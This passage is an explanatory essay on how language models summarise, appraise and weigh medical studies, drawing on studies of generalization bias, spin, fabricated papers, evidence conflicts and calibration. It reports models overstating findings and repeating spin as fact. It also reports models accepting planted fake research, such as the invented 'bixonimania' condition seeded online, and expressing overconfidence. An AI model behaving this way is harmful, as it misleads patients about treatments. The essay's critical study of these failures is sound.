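A summary can cite the right paper and report the correct direction of the result but omit details that limit the finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for this problem in 4,900 summaries of papers from leading journals, written by ten models. They tested the older models from early 2024 and the newer ones in March 2025. They classed a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action.

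One paper reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people. The researchers concluded that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes, leaving out the doses and the time limit. In a study of a procedure for severely blocked leg arteries, the researchers found that the procedure was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully. DeepSeek went further than Llama and called the procedure "safe and effective", although performing it successfully doesn't show that it helps patients.

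Of the 100 medical abstracts the newer models summarised, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The summaries contained many more:

| Model | Broad conclusions, simple request | When told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

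Asking for accuracy made most models worse, and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. They recommend Claude for summaries because its results did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. That advice is less well supported than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest Claude model tested, drew twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts did, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

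These percentages also overstate how often a reader would be misled. One of the counted changes was from "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats among coffee drinkers to "does not significantly increase" them, and most people would take the two to mean much the same. Leaving out the dose, the length of the trial or the type of patient is more serious, because a reader then can't tell whether the result applies to her.

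Human experts did better on the same task. Peters and Chin-Yee compared chatbots' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries specialists had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the chatbots' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). But few patients read *NEJM Journal Watch*. A clinic's website or a press release would be a more realistic comparison, and its writers have more reason to exaggerate.

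### Spin repeated as fact

Sometimes the paper itself contains spin, which is wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, for example by drawing attention away from a disappointing main outcome. Spin is common in abstracts, the summaries at the top of papers, which are often the only part that is free to read. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, cite a finding that about 60% of abstracts had spin when the trial's main result was not statistically significant.

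One example is a trial in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The main outcome was the time until the cancer progressed. The rate of progression was 8% lower with the new treatment, but the 95% interval ran from 26% lower to 14% higher, so the new treatment could have been better or somewhat worse. The abstract concluded that the new treatment was "at least as effective" as the older one, while a version without spin concluded that it "was not more effective".

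Yun and colleagues gave 22 models 30 pairs of abstracts like these, all from cancer trials with no significant main result. Other researchers had earlier rewritten each abstract to remove the spin and tested the pairs on clinicians and cancer researchers. The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. Spin raised the ratings by very different amounts:

| Who rated the treatment | Increase due to spin (points) |
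|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.71 |
| Models, ordinary question | 3.38 |
| Models told whether the abstract contained spin | 1.94 |
| Models asked to look for spin first, then rate the treatment | 1.14 |

Some of the increase is reasonable. In the breast cancer example, the rewritten abstract also reported death rates and another unfavourable outcome that the original left out, so a careful reader had reason to rate the treatment lower. But that doesn't explain why the models reacted nearly five times as strongly as the experts.

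Many models could recognise spin when asked. On average they identified it correctly in 67% of abstracts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 97%. Even the models that were good at spotting spin were more swayed by it than the experts were. This suggests an easy remedy, asking the chatbot whether the abstract exaggerates the results before asking what they mean. The remedy worked less well in a second test, on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. The effect of spin was also smaller in that test, at 1.99 points, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin and removed it less thoroughly than people would have.

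Spin also carried over into plain-language summaries, which many patients ask for. The models rewrote the abstracts at a ten-year-old's reading level. Three of the same models then rated the treatments in these summaries 2.5 to 4.3 points higher if the original abstract had contained spin. No human readers rated the summaries, so the effect on patients is unknown. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less affected by spin.

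### Retracted and fake papers

A chatbot can also accurately report a paper that no one should rely on. Journals retract papers that turn out to contain serious errors or fraud, but copies and summaries usually remain online. A chatbot's training data can't include retractions issued after the data was collected, and a web search may turn up a copy with no retraction notice. A patient can look up the title in PubMed, which labels papers it has recorded as retracted.

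One experiment shows how easily bad research can get into chatbots' answers. Cha reports in *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* that researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" in 2024 and posted made-up studies of it online. The papers named a university that doesn't exist, and one included the line "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, chatbots were mentioning the condition to people who described their symptoms. Cha also describes a January 2026 study in which the most reliable chatbot accepted over 10% of fabricated medical claims and the worst accepted more than half.

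In both cases, the chatbots relied on false information that someone had planted. A check that only compares an answer with its source would miss the error, because the two would agree.

### Checking claims automatically

Researchers have started to use software to check what chatbots say about their sources. The software usually splits an answer into single claims and compares each one with the source it cites. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) applied this method to chatbots with web search. The software can also record whether the source is credible.

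The checker is often another language model, so it can be wrong too. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), GPT-5.5 and two physicians judged whether the cited evidence supported 300 medical claims, and they agreed on 91.3%. Most disagreements were about small inferences. For example, a source might advise against a drug when a kidney function score is below 30, and a model might infer that a patient who scores 72 needs no change of dose. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%, so this checker would wrongly flag some supported claims.

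The same study suggests that training affects how faithfully a model uses its sources. The physicians found no support for 29.9% of claims from a model trained only to reach the right answer, compared with 5.2% from a version also trained to be faithful to its evidence. The researchers deliberately included many suspicious claims in the sample, so neither figure is a typical error rate.

A model can reach the right conclusion without correctly identifying the evidence for it. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 read the reports of 97 trials and judge whether flaws could have biased each one. They compared the models' answers with those of Cochrane reviewers. Then they searched each report for the passages most relevant to the model's explanation and had GPT-5 decide whether those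 passages supported it.

GPT-5's judgement of the overall risk of bias matched the reviewers' exactly in 91% of trials, and in every trial when the researchers merged neighbouring categories. But across all the questions, the passages supported only about 64% of its answers, and slightly fewer of the other two models' answers.

Some of the evidence for GPT-5's unsupported reasons was probably in parts of the reports that the checker never saw, so GPT-5 didn't necessarily make those reasons up. The checker saw only five short passages from each report, and support rose when the researchers supplied more. When GPT-5 did only minimal reasoning, support fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and accuracy from 89.5% to 77.7%.

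The paper's abstract gives the models' accuracy as 90% to 98% across the different types of flaw, but the detailed results go as low as 78%. A chatbot that read only the abstract could summarize it accurately and still give the wrong range.

Asking a chatbot for exact quotations makes its claims easier to check, and the newest models are good at supplying them. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how often nine models backed a clinical claim with a quotation that matched the source word for word. Even by the most lenient count, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for only about 60% of claims. The figure for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash was 98% to 100%.

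A real quotation may not support the claim beside it, or may come from an abstract that makes the results look better than they were. A patient will learn more by asking the chatbot to quote the sentences that describe who took part and report the main outcome, with the numbers for both groups. She can then search the paper for those sentences and, if she doesn't understand them, ask her doctor to check them.

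## Giving strong studies more weight than weak ones

Suppose five observational studies find that women who take a certain supplement have fewer miscarriages, and one large randomised trial finds that it makes no difference. A chatbot could report all six studies correctly and still reach a bad conclusion by giving each one equal weight. Women who take supplements may also be less likely to smoke. If none of the five research teams accounted for this, their agreement adds little evidence that the supplement prevents miscarriages.

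Critical appraisal means judging how far each study's design and conduct justify believing its result. The randomised trial doesn't always deserve the most weight. If 40% of the women in the trial dropped out, or most of them started the supplement too late in pregnancy for it to work, the observational studies could be the better guide.

A chatbot can also repeat what most texts in its training data say without judging the quality of the studies. The answer is often right, since the majority view often rests on good evidence. A correct answer to a well-known question is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can appraise studies. A better test is a question where a quick reading of the studies gives the wrong answer.

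### Matching the conclusions of Cochrane reviews

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave models the same studies that Cochrane's reviewers had used and compared the models' conclusions with the reviewers'. Their test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews. Each question asks how an outcome with one treatment compares with the same outcome with another, and the model can answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The models didn't have to find the studies themselves, so a poor search couldn't explain a wrong answer.

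The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Random guessing would score about 20%. Disagreement between studies was only part of the difficulty, because no model reached 60% even on the questions that had a single study. Some of the questions show what went wrong:

| Question | What the studies reported | Reviewers' conclusion | Models that matched it |
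|---|---|---|---|
| Does adding surgery to chemoradiotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus cause more treatment-related deaths? | Clearly more deaths in both trials | Higher | 21 of 24 |
| Do antibiotics before breast cancer surgery prevent wound infections? | Significantly fewer infections in some of seven trials but not in others | Lower | 2 of 24 |
| Does methylphenidate reduce fatigue in Parkinson's disease? | Significant improvement with the drug but not with placebo, in one trial | No difference | 0 of 24 |
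| Does daily testing, instead of isolation, change the number of Covid infections among school contacts? | No significant difference in one trial, with many staff test results missing | Uncertain effect | 0 of 24 |

The surgery question needed almost no appraisal, since both trials gave the same clear answer. Counting trials fails on questions like the antibiotics one, because several small trials can each be inconclusive and still show a benefit when reviewers pool them. DeepSeek V3 gave the right answer, but it listed the mixed results without combining them, and Polzak and colleagues suspect the answer may have been luck.

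The methylphenidate trial's researchers compared each group with its own starting point and found a significant improvement only in the group that took the drug. That doesn't show that the drug worked better than placebo. Suppose fatigue fell by 6 points with the drug (95% interval 1 to 11) and by 4 points with placebo (−1 to 9). Only the first change is significant, yet the difference between the groups is just 2 points, with an interval from about −5 to 9. The Cochrane reviewers compared the two groups directly and found no difference. DeepSeek V3 repeated the paper's comparison and answered that the drug reduced fatigue.

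#### "Uncertain" and "no difference"

The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference". This confusion could change a patient's decision, because "no difference" suggests that she can skip a treatment without losing anything, while "uncertain effect" means that it could still help or harm her.

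For the school trial, DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" because the trial had found no significant difference. It had the full paper but didn't mention the missing tests or the wide confidence interval that made the reviewers uncertain. It also answered about infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections.

The reviewers' answers are not always a fair standard, though. Polzak and colleagues recorded the answer as "no difference" whenever a review reported "no significant difference", which can also mean that the trials were too small to tell. One question asked whether closing a small hole in the heart prevents strokes better than medication does. None of the three trials found a significant difference in its main analysis, but one came close, and its secondary analyses favoured closure. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", which was marked wrong but was arguably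 the better answer. The review dates from 2015, and results published in 2017 showed fewer strokes with closure in selected patients.

#### When the studies disagree with the review

Polzak and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 scored 92.45% when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41.21% when none did. They take this as a sign that models accept what studies report instead of judging the studies' quality.

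That comparison is partly circular. To decide whether a study agreed with the review, the researchers had DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone. So the questions with no agreement are ones DeepSeek V3 had already got wrong from every study separately, and its poor results on them are unsurprising. The same trend in other models is less circular, but it still relies on DeepSeek V3's labels.

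Accuracy also rose with the certainty rating that the Cochrane reviewers had given the evidence without involving any AI system. This still doesn't isolate a model's ability to appraise evidence, because reviewers often answer "uncertain effect" when the evidence is low-certainty. A model that avoids that answer will do badly on weak evidence even if it notices every flaw.

#### Asking the model to grade the evidence

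An obvious remedy is to tell the model to consider the quality of each study. Polzak and colleagues tried this by prompting the model to act as a Cochrane review author. For each study, the model had to summarise the design and participants and assign a level of evidence from a standard table. It then answered the question from its summaries.

The five models that had done worst improved, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. Models still did worse on weaker evidence. The experiment doesn't show that grading itself is harmful, because the models may have left important details out of their summaries. The table also ranks studies mainly by type, with only a rough distinction between good and poor randomised trials. It is little help when most of the studies are randomised trials that differ in how well researchers ran them.

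#### What the score leaves out

A score of 62.4% doesn't mean a patient would get a wrong answer 38% of the time. The researchers didn't measure how often a second team of experts would agree with the first, and experts do disagree. For example, the HFEA and NICE reached different views on embryo testing and miscarriage from overlapping evidence. Strict scoring also lowered the models' results. DeepSeek V3 answered one question correctly but lost the point because the answer was in bold type.

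The models also had less information than the reviewers. The full text was available for only 114 of the 329 papers in MedEvidence. Abstracts rarely include how many test results were missing or whether staff could guess which treatment the next patient would get. The strongest models usually did better with full papers, and DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 percentage points.

However, the test did not include searching for studies, which a chatbot normally has to do too, and it excluded reviews with more than 12 studies. All 24 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how often today's best models would agree with Cochrane. The worked examples are still useful for testing newer models. Extra medical training probably won't solve the problem, since the medical models in the test did no better than the general models they were built on, and most did worse.

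### Asking for a grade without supplying the studies

A patient might ask a chatbot how strong the evidence for a treatment is. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, had 22 open models rate the evidence for single-sentence medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low, without giving them any studies.

The models graded the claims no better than chance. The typical model chose the right grade 22.2% of the time, while random guessing would score 25%. Across the claims, the correlation between the models' grades and the actual grades was about −0.03, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking and 0 no relationship. Showing the models eight examples first barely helped. Without examples, six of the 22 models couldn't give usable grades.

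Tayebi Arasteh also trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the grade from a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers the model produces as it reads a claim. He measured the classifier's success with the AUROC. If you pick one claim that has a certain grade and one that doesn't, the AUROC is the percent chance that the classifier gives the first claim the higher score for that grade. Guessing at random would score 50 and a perfect classifier 100. The median for the 22 models was 71.8.

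Tayebi Arasteh's checks suggest that the internal classifier mostly learned which words tend to appear in weakly supported claims, rather than detecting a measure of evidence strength that the models leave out of their answers. A classifier that used only the words in each claim, with no language model, scored 78.9. When he trained the internal classifier on claims graded under two systems and tested it on a third, its score fell to 52, about the same as a coin toss.

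The classifier's advantage over the models' stated grades is also less impressive than it looks. The classifier chose the right grade about 47% of the time, but nearly half of the test claims had the grade "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have scored 48.5%. The correlations, 0.34 for the classifier and almost zero for the stated grades, are better evidence of an advantage.

The grades were rough. More than 95% of the graded claims came from a database of trial reports, and their grades depended on how each trial ranked against the others on an automated risk-of-bias score. A human expert who saw only the claim could hardly have guessed that ranking. The study also tested no closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. It therefore reveals little about how well a leading chatbot would grade a treatment, but it is a good reason to ask for the studies behind a grade.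 A rating of "moderate certainty" is useful only if the chatbot can identify the trials and explain why it lowered the rating.

### The order of conflicting documents

A chatbot that weighed documents by quality would reach the same conclusion whichever one it read first. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested this with 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each came with two web pages, one supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. Six open models, all small enough to run on a single powerful computer, answered with different combinations of the pages:

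| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No pages | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% |

The models did no better with both pages than with none, and they did considerably worse if the incorrect page came first. Reversing the order changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. These changes weren't random, because the researchers took each answer from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of letting it generate text.

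One question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol. Given the same information both times, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" when the correct page came first and "no" when it came second, each with a probability of nearly 100%.

The effect varied considerably between models. The newest one, Qwen3.5-9B, was only 2.1 percentage points more accurate when the correct page came first, a difference that chance could explain. Reversing the pages still changed 11.4% of its answers, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out in the average. A patient could therefore still get a wrong answer because of the page order.

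The test was harsh in some ways. The models couldn't answer that the evidence was mixed, and the two Qwen models that can reason before answering had that feature switched off. The documents were ordinary web pages, so the models had few details of study design to weigh. But retrieval software also puts documents in order, and that order may depend more on how closely each one matches the question's wording than on how good the study is. Someone who pastes two papers into a chatbot also chooses an order, usually without thinking about it. She can check whether the order affects the answer by starting a new conversation and pasting the papers in reverse.

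### When the evidence itself is false

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested whether models could write the conclusion of a meta-analysis from the abstracts of its studies. It used 81 meta-analyses published between 2018 and 2025. Three AI judges scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the published one.

In one version of the test, the researchers reversed the findings in every abstract, so that a treatment that had helped appeared not to, and didn't tell the models. These are the average scores for three of the seven models:

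| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the title of the meta-analysis | 2.10 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Only the title, with step-by-step reasoning | 2.90 | 2.70 | 1.77 |
| All the real abstracts | 3.16 | 2.79 | 2.58 |
| The same abstracts with their findings reversed | 1.01 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

Real abstracts helped every model, though o4-mini gained very little. Gemini had the best score in the test, 3.17, when it had to search for the studies among 25,000 abstracts. When given abstracts with reversed findings, all seven models scored lower than they had from the title alone. They wrote coherent conclusions based on the false abstracts, even when their own knowledge would have led to a better answer.

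The scores for real abstracts are probably somewhat generous. Gemini 2.5 Flash helped choose the 81 meta-analyses by judging whether their conclusions followed from the abstracts, and o4-mini was one of the three judges. But the judges' scores agreed fairly well with those of nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or health science, who checked a sample from two of the models.

It is harder to judge whether the models failed when the findings were reversed, because the false abstracts on each topic agreed with one another, and a careful person who didn't know the subject would have believed them too.

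In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) made the false evidence much easier to spot. They took 203 MedEvidence questions, most of which rest on one to three trials, and replaced the treatment throughout each question and its trials. The replacement was an invented word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. The rest of the text stayed the same, so a model might read a realistic trial report in which patients did better on heroin.

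Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly gave the same answers as they had for the real treatments, and none refused to answer. When the researchers supplied no trials, the models answered "uncertain" more often, so they could detect to some extent that the treatments made no sense. With the trials, they largely stopped objecting. One model's reasoning reinterpreted a SIM card as a "flat, possibly absorbable or minimal space-occupying material".

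Telling the models to be sceptical helped only a little. Even then, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher for the replacements than for the real treatments. With two small models, the researchers also added warnings from another AI system or showed the model the answer it had given without the trials. Both made the models slightly more cautious, but the models still tended to accept the evidence.

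In one respect the models answered correctly, because they were asked what the supplied studies showed, and the studies did show a benefit. Accepting "blirbex" was also reasonable, because real new drugs have unfamiliar names. But it is worrying that the models treated mustard gas in much the same way. A patient would want to hear both that the trials reported a benefit and that something was badly wrong with the trials.

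### How much one surprising study should count

If a chatbot always follows the documents it receives, anyone who gets a fake trial into its search results can change its advice. But if it relies on its training over the documents, it will reject trials that overturn established practice, which are often the ones a patient most needs to know about. Training data also contains outdated advice and exaggerated findings, so what a model learned in training isn't a safe fallback.

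Probability theory offers a way to balance the two. Suppose a well-run trial has an 80% chance of a positive result if a treatment works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A badly run trial has the same 80% chance if the treatment works, but its flaws raise the chance of a false positive to 30%. The effect of a positive result then depends on both the trial's quality and how plausible the treatment was beforehand:

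| Chance that the treatment works before the trial | After a positive well-run trial | After a positive badly run trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (did well in earlier trials) | 94% | 73% |
| 10% (promising but untested) | 64% | 23% |
| 0.1% (a toaster) | 1.6% | 0.3% |

The calculation multiplies the odds before the trial by the ratio of the two chances. For the untested treatment, the odds are 1 to 9 and the well-run trial's ratio is 80/5, or 16, so the new odds are 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. The badly run trial's ratio is only 80/30, or about 2.7.

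A good trial should change a chatbot's assessment of an ordinary drug, even one it had rated as unlikely to work. A single trial should not be enough when a treatment has no plausible way of working. The chatbot's estimate of how likely a treatment is to work before considering the trial is a judgement, and it could be wrong. For example, a chatbot that learned about embryo testing mainly from clinic websites might give too little weight to a trial that found no benefit.

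When a study's result conflicts with earlier evidence, the chatbot can report what the study found, explain the conflict, and suggest what would help settle it, such as a second trial by an independent team or a check for a retraction notice. The patient can then see which parts of the answer come from the study and which are the chatbot's own judgement.

### Appraising one paper at a time

The evidence is more encouraging when a newer model appraises one paper at a time and answers detailed questions about it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared four models with seven specialists in cancer, infectious disease and related fields. The researchers chose 24 papers on a disputed theory that a virus similar to one found in mice causes breast cancer. Three experts assessed each paper using a form with up to 77 questions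 about its methods, reliability and findings. A trainee with statistical training answered the more factual questions.

The researchers then treated each model as a fourth expert and checked whether the group's agreement fell. It didn't fall with GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano, and on multiple-choice questions it rose, because these models tended to choose the same answer as most of the experts.

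Agreement was lower with the two Gemini 2.5 models, which scored too leniently. The form listed ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. One paper only compared changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, yet the Gemini models scored it 8 and 10 out of 10. They interpreted the paper correctly but treated a correlation as proof of much more. Such lenient scoring could lead a patient to seek treatment because of a weak study.

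Matching the experts was a weaker test on some questions because the experts' own answers differed. At least two of the three experts agreed on 92% of the multiple-choice answers, but their written answers about methods and limitations overlapped much less. The researchers also used GPT-5 to score how closely the models' written answers matched the experts', although they checked a sample of its scores.

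The models were weaker at finding mistakes inside a paper. The trainee had found 13 contradictions, such as numbers that didn't match. GPT-5 found only one of them when it had the full papers, but 12 when it had just the passages that contained them.

| Model | Contradictions found in full papers | Found in isolated passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
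| GPT-5 Nano | 0 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

The researchers blame the length of the papers. That is plausible, but whoever chose the passages had also done the hardest part of the job, which is knowing where to look. GPT-5 found five real contradictions in the full papers that the trainee had overlooked, but it also reported two that weren't real. A second reader, human or AI, would have helped.

All four models often failed to mention whether a study had enough participants, which is one of the most important questions for a patient to ask. GPT-5 made no factual errors in the 75 written answers the researchers checked, while GPT-5 Nano made seven, including a false claim that a study lacked proper controls. This difference matters because people on free or cheaper plans may get a smaller model.

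In Liang and colleagues' test, GPT-5 also agreed closely with Cochrane reviewers on the overall risk of bias. These results are much better than those from MedEvidence, but the tasks were different. A model can judge each paper well and still combine the results badly, and a detailed form may prompt it to look for flaws that it would ignore in an ordinary conversation. GPT-5 is also newer than any model in the MedEvidence test. The experiments can't show how much each difference matters.

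#### Automating a whole review

A systematic review takes 67 weeks on average, according to research that Polzak and colleagues cite, so there is a strong case for automating parts of it. Companies such as Elicit already sell tools for this. The results above suggest that software is better at extracting information and filling in appraisal forms than at deciding what conflicting studies mean.

Errors also build up when software does every step. If a system has a 95% chance of getting each of five steps right (searching, selecting, extracting, appraising and pooling), and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. People can catch some of these errors by checking the work between steps, but a patient who asks for a finished answer sees only the result of the last step.

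### Starting from an appraisal that experts have done

Models do much better when someone has already selected good evidence for them. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions and counted high-risk errors, which are wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient if someone acted on them.

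| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Documents from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% |
| Explanation written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| Same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |

Searching raised accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, while the clinician's explanation raised it by more than 20. The clinicians knew the right answer when they wrote their explanations, so a real search is unlikely to do as well. The distracting sentence lowered accuracy only slightly, but it increased high-risk errors by about a third.

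For someone making a treatment decision, a recent systematic review or guideline is the closest thing to a clinician's explanation. She can ask the chatbot to find one, report its certainty rating for the outcome she cares about, and then look for trials published since. The chatbot then has less evidence to appraise, and she can check the rating herself.

If no good review exists, a patient can ask the chatbot to list, for each study, whether researchers assigned treatments at random, how many people took part, how many dropped out, and what happened to everyone who started. She can then ask which study is weakest and whether the conclusion would change without it, a check Cochrane reviewers often run. If the case for a treatment depends on the weakest study, she should know that before she pays for it.

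## Confidence that matches the evidence

After weighing the studies, a chatbot still has to tell the patient how sure she can be. "How sure" can mean how likely the chatbot is to be right, how certain the evidence is, or how likely she is to have a good outcome.

Suppose a 42-year-old asks a chatbot whether embryo testing would raise her chance of having a baby, and it replies that the evidence is weak. The chatbot could reasonably be 95% sure of this, because the main trial in women her age was small and inconclusive. Its confidence is high even though the certainty of the evidence is low. The woman's chance of having a baby is a separate number that depends mostly on her age and her embryos.

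There is strong evidence that compression stockings reduce the risk of symptomless clots on long flights, but only about 9 in 1,000 low-risk travellers would avoid one by wearing them.

If the chatbot says "I'm 60% sure that testing helps," the woman can't tell whether the chatbot might be wrong about the trials, whether the trials themselves are weak, or whether testing helps 60 women in 100.

### Measuring calibration

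A model is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They group the answers by stated confidence and find the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers. Then they average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

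Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and gets 62 right. All the answers fall into one group because they have the same stated confidence, so the calibration error is 90 − 62, or 28 percentage points.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence stated for each answer and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and a wrong one adds 0.9², or 0.81. With 62 right answers and 38 wrong ones, the model's score is (62 × 0.01 + 38 × 0.81) / 100, about 0.31. With 62% confidence on every answer, it would have scored about 0.24, the best score it could get using the same confidence throughout.

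But a model that says 62% every time doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. A more useful model would give different levels of confidence to different answers:

| What the model says | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 62 of 100 | 28 points | 0.31 |
| 62% every time | 62 of 100 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% for half, 34% for the other half | 45 of 50 and 17 of 50 | 0 | 0.16 |

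The last two models differ in Brier score but not in calibration error. The Brier score also improves when a model answers more questions correctly, so a good score doesn't prove good calibration.

### Overconfidence on medical questions

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models 2,000 medical exam questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

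| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but one of the worst calibrated, because it was overconfident. The true calibration errors are probably somewhat smaller than the measured ones. The researchers calculated the error separately for each specialty, and with only 100 questions, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an error of a few points.

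The average calibration error ranged from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. That subject includes epidemiology, so it is probably the closest of the 20 to weighing studies. Boie and colleagues write that an error of 10 points means confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten, but that doesn't follow, because an underconfident model can have the same error.

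*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, August 2026) tested how models respond when information is ambiguous or missing. The researchers gave five models 500 questions from the same collection of exams, then replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." They counted an error as confident if the model had stated more than 80% confidence.

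| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confident errors | Chose "insufficient information" once the right option was gone | Confident errors once it was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
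| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

The worst results come from Llama and Mistral, two very small models from 2024, the same year as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5, the only newer model, was slightly underconfident on the ordinary questions. When the right option was missing, it picked a wrong one about 81% of the time, more often than GPT-4o did. But its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 91% to 86%. A reader who saw GPT-5's confidence would have had some warning, but far too little.

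"Insufficient information" wasn't quite right either, because the questions still contained all their clinical details. The accurate answer was "none of these", which the models couldn't choose.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, for example that the information might be insufficient and the model should answer cautiously. Confidence barely changed, which they regard as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But the questions still contained all their original information, and accuracy barely changed either, so a well-calibrated model had no reason to lower its confidence.

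#### Judging trial reports

*A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (Jeon and Lee, 2025) reported much larger calibration errors on a task closer to appraising research. The study tested Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma, two open models with 27 billion parameters. The models read reports of 50 trials and looked for the sentences that covered each item on a standard reporting checklist. Both stated more than 80% confidence on average, and their calibration errors were 78 and 74 points.

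Those errors are misleadingly large. The researchers scored how closely the sentences a model picked matched the ones experts had picked, rather than marking answers right or wrong. The scoring rule was strict, and the average scores were 0.06 and 0.09 out of 1. A model's 84% confidence that it has found a relevant sentence isn't a prediction of an 84% match with an expert's selection. The researchers also cut off each report at 10,000 characters, which probably removed some of the sentences the models were supposed to find.

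The models' confidence had little relation to their performance, with correlations of only 0.18 for Gemma and 0.08 for MedGemma. It also depended heavily on the instructions. Gemma averaged 70% confidence when the researchers supplied worked examples and 91% when they told it to act as an auditor, while MedGemma's average fell from 94% to 75%.

### Whether newer models are better calibrated

OpenAI's models have become better calibrated on exam questions, where GPT-5's calibration error was half of GPT-4o's. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) found no such improvement on a task that matters more for reading studies. Models judged whether a text was faithful to its source document and stated how confident they were. Hsiao first used ordinary instructions, then added a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for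 both answers before choosing one.

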